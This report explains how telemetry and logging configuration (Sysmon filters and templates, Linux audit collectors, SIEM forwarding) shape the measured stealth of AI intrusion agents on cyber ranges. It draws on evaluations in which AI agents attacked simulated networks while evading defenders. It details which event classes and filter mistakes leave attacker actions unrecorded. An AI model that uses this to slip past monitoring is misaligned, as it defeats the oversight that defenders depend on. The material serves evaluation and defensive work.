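# How logging configuration changes the measured stealth of AI intruders

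## What a stealth score measures and which records it rests on

A stealth score is any number that describes how well an intruder in a computer network avoided notice, such as the share of test attacks that went undetected or the time before defenders reacted. Security teams have long measured the stealth of human testers, and evaluators now measure it for AI intrusion agents too. The score depends partly on the agent and partly on what the machines around it recorded.

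An AI intrusion agent is a large language model that uses tools, above all a command shell, to pursue an objective inside a network. The model proposes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats without a person choosing the steps. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an account by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of real incidents in which such agents probed organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession, knocked some of them offline and gained a foothold in others. The weaknesses were old and the tools common, but attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost.

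Evaluators cannot let an agent attack a real company, so they build a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs several. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 hosts with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Ranges came after a simpler test, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent attacks a vulnerable server to find a hidden string. These challenges are easy to grade, but Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, complained that they seldom model good defensive monitoring, and described an agent's ability to escape a monitoring system as "probably the first thing that I want to check".

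AISI's own ranges did not yet allow that check in mid-2026 because they lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. The omission mattered more by the end of the year, when models could reliably solve even a hardened range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with no planted route to compromise, which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run (12 of 12 and 11 of 11, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The range ran automated endpoint protection but, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it had no security operations centre, the team that watches alerts and responds to them, and no incident response by people or by AI. A perfect success rate under those conditions is little evidence of whether defenders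 would have noticed the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

After an agent solved each of their capture-the-flag challenges in under an hour, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) similarly argued in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Stealth also may not improve along with other offensive skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, which tested the model together with OpenAI, reports that it scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, up from 85% for its predecessor, but 52% on evasion tasks, up from 51%. The suite has only 22 challenges across three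 domains, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure stealth separately from skill.

### From an action to a score

Suppose a word processor on an ordinary Windows workstation starts the calculator. The event is harmless but useful to follow, because a document that launches another program is a familiar sign of a malicious attachment, and a defender may well have a rule for it.

The chain begins when Windows creates a process, which is a running instance of a program. A sensor, which is software or hardware that observes activity and writes records, has to observe this. A Windows host may have several sensors, including the auditing built into Windows, Sysmon (a free Microsoft tool that logs system activity) and an endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent, which is commercial or open-source software that records, detects and sometimes blocks activity on a host. Network sensors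 such as Zeek turn traffic into logs, but starting a local program need not send any traffic, in which case Zeek has nothing to observe.

A sensor usually records only some of what it observes, because a busy computer creates processes all day and storage costs money. The sensor's settings determine which observations it keeps. Some settings filter by event class, meaning a category of recorded activity such as process creation, registry change or network connection. Others filter by content, such as the program's name or folder. An administrator who regards the calculator as noise could reasonably exclude it by name.

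If the observation passes the filter, the sensor writes a record, which is a structured entry with fields for the time, the host, the user and the program that started. It may also include the parent process, which launched that program, and the full command line. Telemetry means the records that sensors on hosts and networks produce about activity.

At this point the record may exist only on the workstation. Forwarding software has to copy it to the SIEM (security information and event management), the central system that collects records from many machines and runs detection rules on them. A detector then reads the records and judges whether something is suspicious. It can be a rule, a statistical model, an analyst or an AI defender. A simple rule might raise an alert when the parent process is a word processor and the new program is not on a short list of expected ones. Our record matches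 this rule, provided that it has a parent field. A record with the calculator's name and no parent would still reach the SIEM, but the rule would not raise an alert.

An alert is a detector's notice that one or more records look suspicious. Testers differ in how they treat records that trigger no alert. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection ManageEngine 2026* (2026) credits a product with covering attack steps based on alerts, relevant telemetry or both, and lists the two separately. A step that left a record but no alert can therefore count as covered in that test, while the same step would add to the intruder's measured stealth in an evaluation that counts only alerts.

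In the last link, the evaluator produces the score by counting the alerts or noting the time of the first one. Only the rule contains detection logic. The other links between the action and the score belong to the telemetry configuration, the settings that determine which activity leaves a record, in what detail, and whether the record reaches the detector. EDR products blur this division, since a single agent may observe, filter, record, match rules and block the program before it acts further.

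The evaluator also needs ground truth to judge the result, meaning an account of what the intruder did that does not depend on the defender's telemetry. This is easy to get for an AI agent, because the software that runs the agent's commands can log every one of them. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in 20 runs on two ranges and collected the execution logs of both sides. Such a log is incomplete as ground truth because it contains only the commands and their output, and a single command can start a dozen processes that do not appear in it.

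### The kinds of stealth score

The simplest score is the share of runs in which the defender never detected the intruder, but even this depends on how the runs are counted. *Synthetic APTs* reports three undetected runs in its text but lists four in its results table, which marks another three as not applicable (in one of them, the range's console had crashed). The undetected share is 15% (three of 20) using the text's count and 20% (four of 20) using the table's, or 24% (four of 17) if the runs marked not applicable are excluded.

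Counting alerts gives a finer measure than the share of undetected runs, because it distinguishes an agent that triggered one rule from an agent that triggered fifty. The count also depends on how the detector groups events, since a thousand failed logins may produce a thousand alerts or a single one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges (2026)* uses the volume of alerts as a rough sign of noisy behaviour. The agent, though prompted to go slowly and blend in with normal traffic, scanned ports and guessed passwords, which generated high volumes of alerts.

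Time to detection runs from the intruder's first action to the defender's first alert or response. In their method, Balassone and colleagues start the clock at the attacker's first *observable* action and stop it at an alert, a log entry or a response. The caption to their results drops both the word "observable" and the log entry. These differences affect the measurement because what is observable depends on the sensors, and if a log entry alone stops the clock, an intruder can count as detected before any rule has fired. The choice between evidence and response also matters with human defenders. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an exercise in which an organisation found evidence of a human attack team's initial activity but failed to act on it promptly. Its time to detection would be short if the clock stopped at the evidence and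 a good deal longer if it stopped at the response.

Undetected runs have no detection time, so an average over detected runs leaves out the runs in which the intruder stayed hidden best. The 13 detection times in the table of *Synthetic APTs* average about 44 minutes. Counting the four undetected runs at the full length of the attacker's session, about five and a half hours, raises the mean to about 111 minutes but the median only from 30 to 35. A short detection time also does not mean that the defence was good. In the run with the fastest detection, at 8 minutes, the attacker went on to take all 12 hosts.

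A stealth score can also be a judge's rating of the agent's conduct. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) ran eight models through 14 small attack scenarios, five times each, and gave three language-model judges the full trajectory of every run (each command, its arguments and its output). Each judge decides whether the agent committed a stealth failure, such as leaking a stolen password into the target's logs or continuing to scan at full speed after the server had started refusing requests. Each judge also gives a score between 0 and 1. The panel's verdict is the majority vote, and its score is the mean of the three scores.

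Dawson and Wood compute three figures from these verdicts. The safe success rate is the fraction of valid runs in which the agent solved the task and the panel found no failure. The reckless solve rate is the fraction in which the agent solved the task but the panel found a failure, so the two add up to the overall solve rate. Stealth@Solve is the panel's mean score over solved runs only. No model had a safe success rate above 54%.

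The share of undetected runs, the number of alerts and the time to detection all depend on the defender's telemetry. If the sensors on the range record less, each of these measures can improve without any change in the agent's behavior. The judges in StealthBench read the agent's own trajectory, so changing the logging configuration does not change their rating. However, the rating measures the agent's conduct against a rubric, not whether a real defender would have noticed it. The judges are also language models, and Dawson and Wood report that they diverge on noise discipline, which is whether the agent did more than it needed to. The rating is therefore better used alongside a detection-based score than in place of one.

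### What a low alert count can mean

An agent may trigger few alerts because it did little. It may have reached its objective in a handful of well-chosen steps, which takes skill, or it may have been unable to get past the first login page. An alert count alone does not distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to report stealth together with success, as the safe success rate does.

An agent can also go undetected when the sensors record its actions but no rule fires. If the detector is an analyst or an AI defender, the equivalent is that they could read the record but did not react to it. This kind of stealth depends on the particular rules or defender, and better rules might remove it.

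The remaining possibility is that the activity never reached the SIEM, because no sensor observed it, a filter dropped it, or the forwarder failed to deliver the sensor's record. No detection rule in the SIEM could then have fired. The agent may have chosen that path deliberately, but it may equally have happened on a gap that an administrator left to save money.

Published results show how hard it is to tell from the outside why an attacker went undetected. In one run of *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords, and the defender never detected it. In a table of detections, that run looks the same as one in which the attacker was quiet. In a separate exercise, AISI had agents look for weaknesses in a staging environment whose defences mirrored those of its production environment. The agents found problems worth patching, but one basic commercial alerting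 system flagged none of their activity. That result alone doesn't show whether the system lacked the relevant records or had them but had no rule for them.

An evaluator who keeps both the ground truth and the SIEM's records can determine why a given action raised no alert. In the calculator example, if the ground truth contains no such program start, there was nothing to detect. If the ground truth contains the start and the SIEM holds a complete record of it, the rule is at fault. If the SIEM holds no record of the start, or one without the parent field that the rule needs, the telemetry configuration caused the missed detection.

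The stealth score depends on both the detection rules and the records, and a comparison that changes both at once cannot separate their effects. The following chapters therefore keep the rules fixed and vary the records. For an existing attack, replay, which runs the detectors again on saved records, suits this comparison better than repeating the attack, because an AI agent rarely takes the same path twice and a new run would introduce other differences. Replay can show what a configuration that logs less would have missed, as long as the original run saved the fuller set of records.

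## How unrecorded activity is counted as stealth

An action that no sensor records triggers no alert, so an evaluator who measures stealth by counting alerts treats the action as stealthy. A short formula shows how large this effect can be and why repeating the test does not remove it.

### The detection formula

Suppose that an intruder takes n actions during a run. For action i, let r be the probability that a sensor records it, d the probability that the record reaches the detector in time, and f the probability that a rule fires on the record once it has arrived. The action raises an alert with probability r·d·f and fails to raise one with probability 1 − r·d·f. If the actions are independent of each other, the run stays undetected only when every action fails to raise an alert, so

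P(detected) = 1 − Π(1 − rᵢ·dᵢ·fᵢ)

where Π stands for the product over all n actions. The share of undetected runs estimates that product.

The score does not show which of the three factors was low. An action with r and d at 0.9 and f at 0.25 has about a 20% chance of raising an alert. So does an action that the sensor records one time in five and that a perfect rule always catches once recorded. A better rule could raise the first action's chance to 81%, but it could not raise the second's, which is limited by how often the sensor records the action.

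If the sensor's settings exclude an action's event class, r is zero; otherwise it should be close to one, though it may be lower on a busy machine. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured event loss in several Linux systems that record which process touched which file or connection. They ran workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 launches of a trivial program, and counted how many appeared in the output. CamFlow lost none of the process launches but about 95% of the events in both the file and the network workload. SPADE, which relies on Linux's standard audit service, lost 91–99%. eAudit lost nothing in any workload, but it only writes a raw stream of events and skips the resource-intensive step of linking them into a graph. These workloads produce tens of thousands of events in succession,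 so losses on a quiet machine may well be smaller. But an AI agent that scans quickly could create a similar load by itself, and r would then depend partly on the agent's speed.

The term d accounts for records that exist but fail to arrive. *Ellipsis* (2022) explains that the Linux kernel compares an event with the configured audit rules and puts a matching record into a buffer, from which separate programs later move it to storage. The system also lost audit events in that study's tests. An evaluator can count a loss in the buffer under either r or d, but not both. A later chapter covers the rest of the route to the SIEM. The definition includes "in time" because a record that arrives after the run has ended cannot affect a score based on live alerts.

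The last factor, f, depends on the logging configuration as well as the rules. In the calculator example, a record without the parent field makes f zero even though r and d are both one. For a human or AI defender, f also depends on how much else they have to read.

### Where independence fails

The formula treats each action as an independent chance of detection, but real actions often are not independent. If each of the 80,000 undetected password guesses in *Synthetic APTs* had independently carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an alert, the probability of no alerts would have been about 10⁻³⁵. The guesses evidently went undetected for a shared reason, such as a missing record or a defender that never looked in the right place, so all 80,000 gave the defender hardly more opportunity for detection than one would have.

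Detection may also require several records together. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate intrusions, gives the example of a record of a new file that identifies the program responsible only by a process number. A separate process record links this number to a program, so both records are needed. Of the attack actions that the complete logs could support, 70.1% needed at least two records, so losing one record can leave the others insufficient. However, 63.4% of the actions had more than one sufficient combination of records, so losing one does not always matter.

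The independence assumption fails most clearly when the evaluator does not know the logging configuration. Suppose an agent makes 12 network connections, a rule catches each recorded connection with probability 0.2, and there is an even chance that the range records connections at all. With r = 0.5, the formula gives a detection probability of 0.72. But the range records either all 12 connections or none, so the correct figure is half of 0.93, or about 0.47. The formula is safer when the evaluator fixes the configuration first and then sets r separately for each event class.

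### A switched-off event class

Suppose two hypothetical agents operate in the same simulated network. Agent A launches 10 processes and makes 1 internal connection, while agent B launches 2 processes and makes 12 connections. Every record reaches the detector, and a rule catches each recorded event independently with probability 0.2. The probability of detecting an agent with k recorded events is therefore 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

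| Records that the sensors keep | Agent A detected | Agent B detected |
|---|---|---|
| Process launches only | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Internal connections only | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.96 |

When the sensors record only processes, agent B looks far stealthier than agent A. When they also record connections, the ranking reverses, although the agents behave the same way and the rules are no better at catching an event. The added records barely change agent A's chance of detection, because its 10 process launches had already made detection likely. They greatly increase agent B's chance, because the process-only configuration left out 12 of its 14 actions.

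The figure of 0.36 correctly measures how often a defender who records only process launches would detect agent B. It would be wrong to treat it as a property of the agent or apply it to an organisation that monitors its internal traffic.

This error is systematic, so more runs do not correct it. After 20 runs with process records only, a typical result would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.57. After 2,000 runs, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.38. The additional runs reduce random error, but the missing event class sets r to zero in every run, so the estimate converges on 0.36 instead of 0.96. Evaluators can mistake this consistency for a sign of a good measurement.

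Sensors can also lose records at random. If they recorded both event classes but lost half of all records, agent A's detection probability would be 0.69 and agent B's 0.77. Both figures are too low, and more runs would not raise them. The agents still rank as they would with complete records, because the loss affects their actions evenly. A missing event class is worse for comparisons, since it makes whichever agent works in that class look stealthier.

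Ordinary health checks may not reveal that logging settings exclude some activity. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) accepts a run only if, among other conditions, the required streams of records are nonempty and the counters of dropped records read zero. Such checks should catch a dead sensor or an overflowing buffer. However, a working sensor set to exclude one class of events still produces a nonempty stream, and its drop counter stays at zero because the sensor never creates records of those events.

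### A ceiling on recall and a limit on time

Recall here is the share of the intruder's actions that a detector catches. Even a perfect detector, with f equal to one throughout, cannot on average catch more than the share of actions whose records reach it. With process records only, that limit is 2 of 14 actions (14%) for agent B and 10 of 11 (91%) for agent A. The limit on detecting the run as a whole is much higher, since a perfect detector needs only one record to notice agent B. A defender might also infer a missing action from a neighboring record, for example when a command line names the host that the program connects to. The neighboring record then counts as evidence of the action, so r is not really zero.

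*APTInvestBench* measures how the available logs limit the share of an attacker's actions that an investigator can establish. Its logs are synthetic and mix normal background activity with attacks that the researchers reconstructed from incident reports. The researchers decided in advance which combinations of records are enough to establish each action. In the ten attacks of their main experiment, the complete logs support 97.3% of the actions, endpoint records alone support 85.3%, and network records alone support 37.3%. An investigator who has only the network records cannot properly establish the remaining actions, however capable it is.

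The benchmark also has its own version of the detection formula:

K/N = (R/N) · (O/R) · (K/O)

N is the number of attack actions, and R is the number of those that the available records can support. O is the number for which the AI investigator's searches returned sufficient records, and K is the number for which its final report cited them. R/N corresponds roughly to r·d, while O/R and K/O split f into finding the evidence and using it. Averaged over eleven models and seven logging conditions, the searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the supportable actions, and the reports cited it for only 25.0%, so better records would have removed only part of the loss. These figures measure investigation rather than first detection, because every investigator started with three leads, one of them from the real attack.

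Missing records also affect time to detection. If a run ends after five hours without an alert, the evaluator knows only that detection would have taken more than five hours. Statisticians call this a censored observation. It would be wrong to leave the run out or to enter five hours as its detection time.

A simple method for censored data assumes that the chance of detection per minute is constant and estimates the mean time to detection by dividing the total time observed by the number of detections. For the *Synthetic APTs* results, this gives about 146 minutes, compared with 44 and 111 minutes from those two shortcuts. The assumption is doubtful here because about half of the 13 detections came quickly, while the four undetected runs lasted hours.

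The constant-rate method assumes that the defender would eventually have detected every intruder. This assumption fails if an intruder acts only in event classes that the sensors don't record, because it then has no detection time, however long the run lasts. The configuration may also make the measured delay shorter than the real one if the evaluator starts timing at the first observable action and the sensors miss the agent's first actions.

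### When more records make detection harder

Holding f at 0.2 as the number of records grows is fair for a rule that checks one record at a time, as long as somebody reads its alerts. But most of the extra records come from ordinary activity, and some of them will set off rules. If a network produces a million harmless records a day and its rules wrongly fire on one in 10,000, defenders receive 100 false alerts a day. Enabling an event class that triples the volume, with the same error rate, raises that to 300, while the intruder may have contributed only a dozen records. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviews this problem, which is named for the mistake of judging a detector by its error rate while ignoring how rare attacks are.

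The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes alert fatigue in human analysts to the conflict between rules designed to miss little and the analysts' limited capacity. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared analysts who received 86% false alarms with analysts who received 50%. At the higher rate, analysts took 40% longer and their median precision, the share of alerts they judged real that were real, was 47% lower. The experiment found no significant difference in sensitivity, the ability to recognise true alarms. This suggests that a high rate of false alarms may delay detection more than prevent it, although the experiment varied the proportion of false alarms, not the amount of logging.

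The invented agents show roughly how much lost attention would cancel the benefit of more records. Adding connection records gives the defender only one more chance to catch agent A, so if the added volume lowers f from 0.20 to just under 0.184, agent A becomes harder to detect than before. For agent B, f would have to fall to about 0.03 before the added records did harm. The same amount of distraction can therefore leave the defender better off against one intruder and worse off against another.

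AI defenders can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and they have to choose which records to search for. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI investigators on three versions of attacks: a clean one with the core evidence, a noisy one with harmless or distracting activity added, and a raw one that opened a broader stretch of the source logs. On short attacks, the share of steps for which GPT-5.5 came across relevant evidence fell from 100% in the clean version to 92% in the noisy one and 83% in the raw one. For GLM-5.2, it fell from 100% to 89% and then 64%. On medium-length attacks, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose from 75% in the clean version to 84% in the raw one.

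Removing a log source entirely produced some odd results in *APTInvestBench*. GPT-5.6-Luna cited sufficient evidence for 24.4% of actions with the complete logs but for 43.9% without the network records. The comparison includes only actions that both sets of logs could support, so the gain did not come from a change in which actions could be documented. Without the network records, the model documented more actions overall but only half of those it had documented with the complete logs.

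Across all eleven models, the same change lowered the share only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%, so GPT-5.6-Luna's gain was not typical. The reports omitted 35.5% of the actions that the models had documented with complete logs, but newly documented actions made up for most of these losses. Some of the losses occurred because agents failed to adapt. In one run, an agent tried to search a web log that it no longer had and never found the endpoint records that would have been sufficient.

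The type of record removed matters more than the number. In one of the benchmark's conditions, removing the records needed to establish selected attack actions lowered the ceiling from 97.3% to 85.3%. Removing an equal number of harmless records left it at 97.3%. A filter that discards only background noise can therefore reduce the defender's workload without hiding attack actions, but it is difficult to know beforehand which records are noise.

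### What Linux collectors can record

Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, tried to work out systematically which records a defender needs. They gathered 260 reports on advanced attacks and 7,098 attack cases covering 268 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior. GPT-3.5 then broke each attack description into statements of who did what to which target, identified the effect on the system, and proposed something to monitor. If an attacker ran a script, for example, the effect was program execution and the proposed item was process creation. This yielded 85 items to monitor, including login records, firewall changes and file hashes.

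The researchers compared four existing Linux collectors and their own system, FEAD, with this list. FEAD divides monitoring tasks among existing collectors and adds new ones where a gap remains.

| Collector | What it is | Items covered (of 85) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | Recorder built on the kernel's security checks | 34 | 40.0% |
| Auditd | Linux's standard audit service | 42 | 49.4% |
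| eAudit | Research recorder that runs small programs in the kernel | 48 | 56.5% |
| Auditbeat | Security-oriented extension of Auditd | 64 | 75.3% |
| FEAD | The researchers' combination | 71 | 83.5% |

The list slightly understates the coverage of Linux collectors, because six of its 85 items concern the registry, a Windows settings database that Linux does not have. Without those items, Auditd would cover 53% of the list and FEAD 90%, and the collectors would rank in the same order. The differences are large enough to matter for a stealth score. The operators of two ranges could both truthfully report that they log Linux activity, even if one uses a collector that covers almost twice as many kinds of activity as the other's.

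These percentages measure what a collector can record, not how often it detects an intruder. An installation with narrow rules will record less, and losses under load reduce the amount further. eAudit covers only 14 more items than CamFlow, but in tests by Houssel and colleagues it kept every file and network event while CamFlow lost about 95% of them. The list also gives each item equal weight, so the record of a system crash counts as much as the start of a process. An intruder whose actions all fall within CamFlow's 34 items gains nothing from the absence of the other 51. *CUSTOS* (2026) states a similar limit for its own coverage measure, the weighted share of an access record's fields that a log source can fill in. That share bounds how much context investigators can reconstruct and does not measure detection.

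Wang, Bu and colleagues tested how the additional monitoring items affect detection by reproducing two attacks and running their detector with and without the items. Average recall was 100% with the items and 98.5% without them, a difference that corresponds to one missed element out of 34 in one of the attacks. Precision fell from 97.2% to 76.3% when they removed the items. In this case, the extra records barely helped the detector find more of the attacks, but they reduced false alarms. The test covered only two attacks and one detector, so the result may not generalize.

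## Sysmon configuration templates

On Windows, many of the records that reach a detector come from Sysmon. Its configuration file can turn almost any event class on or off, or keep only some of its events. Writing this file from scratch is laborious, so administrators commonly start from one of a few public templates. The maintainers of those templates therefore have a lot of influence over what detectors receive.

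### What Sysmon records

Sysmon consists of a driver and a background service. The driver starts early while Windows boots and captures activity, which the service writes to the Windows event log (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024, *Sysmon v15.15*). Sysmon's records have their own channel in that log, so they reach the SIEM only if forwarding software collects the channel. Sysmon raises no alerts. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*, no single event indicates malicious activity, and the events become meaningful when an analyst links several of them.

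Sysmon has 29 numbered event types, not counting its own error messages. The table lists the types most relevant to an intrusion. The last column, taken from *Building a Detection Foundation* (Perez, 2026), gives the number of attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue for which each type can supply evidence.

| Event class (Sysmon's numbers) | What a record shows | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Process creation (1) | The program, its parent, both command lines and a hash of the program file | 452 |
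| File creation (11) | A new or overwritten file and the process responsible | 174 |
| Network connection (3) | Addresses, ports and the process that made the connection | 151 |
| Image load (7) | A library or other code file that a process loaded | 109 |
| Registry change (12–14) | A change to an entry in the Windows settings database | 86 |
| Process access (10) | One process opening another, for example to read its memory | 77 |
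| WMI subscription (19–21) | A standing instruction to act when a condition arises | 7 |
| DNS query (22) | The host name that a process looked up | Not given |

The counts do not show how often intruders use a technique, or whether one record is enough to detect it. WMI (Windows Management Instrumentation) is an interface for administering Windows computers. Intruders use its subscriptions to keep their access because a subscription can run a program automatically, for instance shortly after every restart.

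Some of the more useful classes also produce the most records. Sysmon does not log network connections or image loads by default because of their volume. Russinovich and Garnier advise recording process access only with filters, since diagnostic programs may open other processes constantly. Perez finds DNS queries on workstations too noisy to be of much use and would rather collect them from network equipment, though he values them on servers. An administrator who needs to save storage will probably cut network connections, image loads and process access first, though Perez links each of them to between 77 and 151 techniques.

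The settings also affect how much detail a record contains. A default installation includes a SHA1 hash of the program file, a short fingerprint that identifies its contents. According to Russinovich and Garnier, a settings file that names no hash algorithm defaults to "None". In either case, a detector that looks up SHA256 hashes of known malware would find nothing to match, even though Sysmon recorded the launch.

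Sysmon gives every process an identifier that stays unique even when Windows reuses process numbers, so an analyst can trace a network connection back to the launch of the program that made it. If a filter drops the launch record, the connection record still identifies the program, but the analyst can no longer look up its command line or parent process.

### Sysmon as a Windows component

Until recently, administrators had to download Sysmon and install it on each machine. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would build the tool into Windows. It released the feature to the Release Preview channel, a late test stage, in February 2026 (*Releasing Windows 11 Builds 26100.7918 and 26200.7918 to the Release Preview Channel*, 2026). According to TurboGeek's *Windows 11 Now Has Built-In Sysmon*, the feature arrived in a regular Windows 11 update in March 2026. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*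 now lists it as an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025.

Sysmon is off by default in Windows 11. An administrator has to enable the feature and then run an installation command, which starts Sysmon with its default configuration unless the command specifies a settings file. A cyber range built from an up-to-date copy of Windows 11 may therefore contain Sysmon but produce no Sysmon records.

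Windows Update now replaces the program files of the Sysmon edition built into Windows but keeps the existing configuration, so two test campaigns a few months apart can use different versions of Sysmon even though nobody edited the settings. Windows Update doesn't replace the separately downloaded edition, and the two editions cannot run on the same machine.

Another difference is that the built-in version writes the readable text of each event in the device's language, while the underlying XML data stays the same everywhere. Microsoft warns that software that processes the readable text may need changes on non-English systems. On such a system, a rule that looks for an English phrase could miss an event even if it was recorded and arrived on time.

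### How the settings determine what Sysmon writes

A configuration is an XML file, written as nested tags. It has a filter tag for each event class the author wants to control, and each filter's `onmatch` attribute is set to "include" or "exclude". Each rule inside a filter compares one field of the event with a value, such as a program's name or a port number.

| Filters for an event class | What Sysmon writes |
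|---|---|
| Include filter with rules | Only events that match |
| Exclude filter with rules | All events except those that match |
| Both | Events that match the include filter but not the exclude filter |
| Empty include filter | Nothing |
| Empty exclude filter | Every event |
| No filter | Depends on the default for that class |

An empty include filter switches its event class off, because no event can match a list with no entries. This is easy to misread as including the whole class. Sysmon records every event in the class when the exclude filter is empty, because nothing is excluded.

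Sysmon joins filter rules on the same field with OR, so two rules that name different browsers match either browser. Cook (2019), one of the developers, explains in *Sysmon* that rules on different fields had always been documented as joined with AND, but the tool used a mixture of AND and OR that depended on the fields and events involved. Version 8.02 applied AND consistently, which broke the configurations of users who had come to rely on OR.

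Version 9.0 therefore introduced rule groups, which let an author specify AND or OR. If a file doesn't specify one, the default depends on its schema version, a number in the opening tag that identifies the edition of the configuration format. The default is OR for schema version 4.1 or lower and AND for anything higher. The schema version is separate from the Sysmon version, so a new Sysmon can still read an old file.

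Changing the schema version can change what Sysmon records even if the rules stay the same. A stricter AND makes a filter match fewer events, so Sysmon records fewer events if the filter includes them and more if it excludes them. Cook reports that several users had this problem when they raised the schema version to 4.21 to record DNS queries.

A rule group can also contain sets of rules, each with its own AND or OR, as SOC Prime's *Sysmon Rules Guide* describes. These compound rules allow narrow exclusions, such as excluding a program only when a particular parent process starts it. Perez recommends them for network connections, where an exclusion based on a single field removes more events than intended.

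Guides disagree about whether Sysmon logs event classes that have no filter in the configuration file. Russinovich and Garnier, writing for Microsoft, state that network connections and image loads are off unless an administrator enables them. WhatsUp Gold's *How to Tune Windows System Monitor (Sysmon)* claims instead that Sysmon automatically includes any event type missing from the filter. The SIEM vendor Splunk warns that without a custom file Sysmon will either monitor a small predefined subset or flood the log, which does not settle the question. Microsoft's account deserves more trust here, but it does not state a default for every class. A template author can avoid the uncertainty by writing a filter for each class, even an empty one, and an evaluator can check what Sysmon logs by triggering a harmless event in each class and looking for the record.

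### Two events and a small configuration

The following file is an invented example, not a recommendation. It concerns the calculator from the first chapter and uses `explorer.exe`, the program behind the Windows desktop, which is the parent of programs a user opens by hand.

```xml
<Sysmon schemaversion="4.90">
  <EventFiltering>
    <RuleGroup name="calculator" groupRelation="and">
      <ProcessCreate onmatch="exclude">
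        <Image condition="image">calc.exe</Image>
        <ParentImage condition="image">explorer.exe</ParentImage>
      </ProcessCreate>
    </RuleGroup>
    <NetworkConnect onmatch="include" />
  </EventFiltering>
</Sysmon>
```

Suppose an employee opens the calculator from the desktop. Sysmon detects the new process and checks it against the `ProcessCreate` filter. The program is `calc.exe`, which matches the `Image` rule, and its parent is `explorer.exe`, which matches the `ParentImage` rule. The group joins these rules with AND, so the event matches the exclude filter and Sysmon doesn't log it.

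Now a word processor starts the calculator. The `Image` rule matches again, but the `ParentImage` rule does not, because the parent is the word processor. With AND, the event does not match the exclude filter, so Sysmon writes a record that contains the parent. If the record reaches the SIEM, the detection rule from the first chapter can fire.

If the author had written "or" in the group, one matching field would have been enough to exclude the event, and the suspicious launch would have left no Sysmon record. The file would also have excluded every other program that a user opens from the desktop, because the parent alone would match. Sysmon would load either version of the file without an error. Without the rule group, the fields would still be combined with AND at schema version 4.90, where that is the default, but with OR at version 4.1.

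The `NetworkConnect` line is an empty include filter, so this configuration records no network connections. Changing "include" to "exclude" would make it record all of them.

### The public templates

The best-known template is *sysmon-config* (SwiftOnSecurity, 2017), by a pseudonymous security commentator. SwiftOnSecurity intended it as both a starting point for monitoring system changes and a tutorial, with a comment on virtually every line. Its filters are designed to affect performance as little as possible. The template does not track logins, which SwiftOnSecurity calls vital for investigating incidents. An attack that relies mostly on stolen passwords would therefore leave much of its evidence in the Windows Security log instead.

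The heavy filtering was designed for human analysts. Logpoint's *Sysmon & Alerts* reproduces a related template whose comments describe years of work to filter as much as possible on the client, so that people could analyse intrusions by hand. That trade-off makes sense for a small team of analysts. An automated detector can process many more records, so the same filtering may remove evidence it could have used, although false alarms limit how much extra data helps.

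Detection engineer Florian Roth maintains a fork of this template, a modified copy developed separately. Antisyphon Training's *Sysmon Top3* (2025) recommends the fork to beginners because it is newer and easier to read than the original. The fork has a rule group for each event type. For some types it logs everything except a baseline of known good activity, and for others it logs only specific events. It uses no compound rules, so Antisyphon Training suggests moving on to sysmon-modular after learning the basics.

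Olaf Hartong's *sysmon-modular* is a collection of small rule files, sorted into folders by event class or group of related classes. A script merges them into one configuration, and users can leave out modules or add their own. SwiftOnSecurity describes the collection as far more exhaustive than sysmon-config and says it can act as a superset. Hartong also publishes several ready-made variants, which differ more than their shared name suggests.

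| Template | Design aim | Treatment of event classes |
|---|---|---|
| SwiftOnSecurity | Readable introduction with low load | Filters heavily on the host; leaves logins to other logs |
| Roth's fork | More recent development of the same file | Excludes normal activity in some classes; includes selected events in others |
| sysmon-modular, balanced | General use | Combines include and exclude modules for the various classes |
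| sysmon-modular, balanced with file deletion | General use with more evidence preserved | Also records deletions and saves copies of deleted files |
| sysmon-modular, exclusions only | Very detailed logging | Records all classes, minus the exclusions |
| sysmon-modular, research | Short studies of one technique | Records with extreme detail |
| sysmon-modular, Defender supplement | Use alongside Microsoft's EDR product | Avoids events that the product already supplies |

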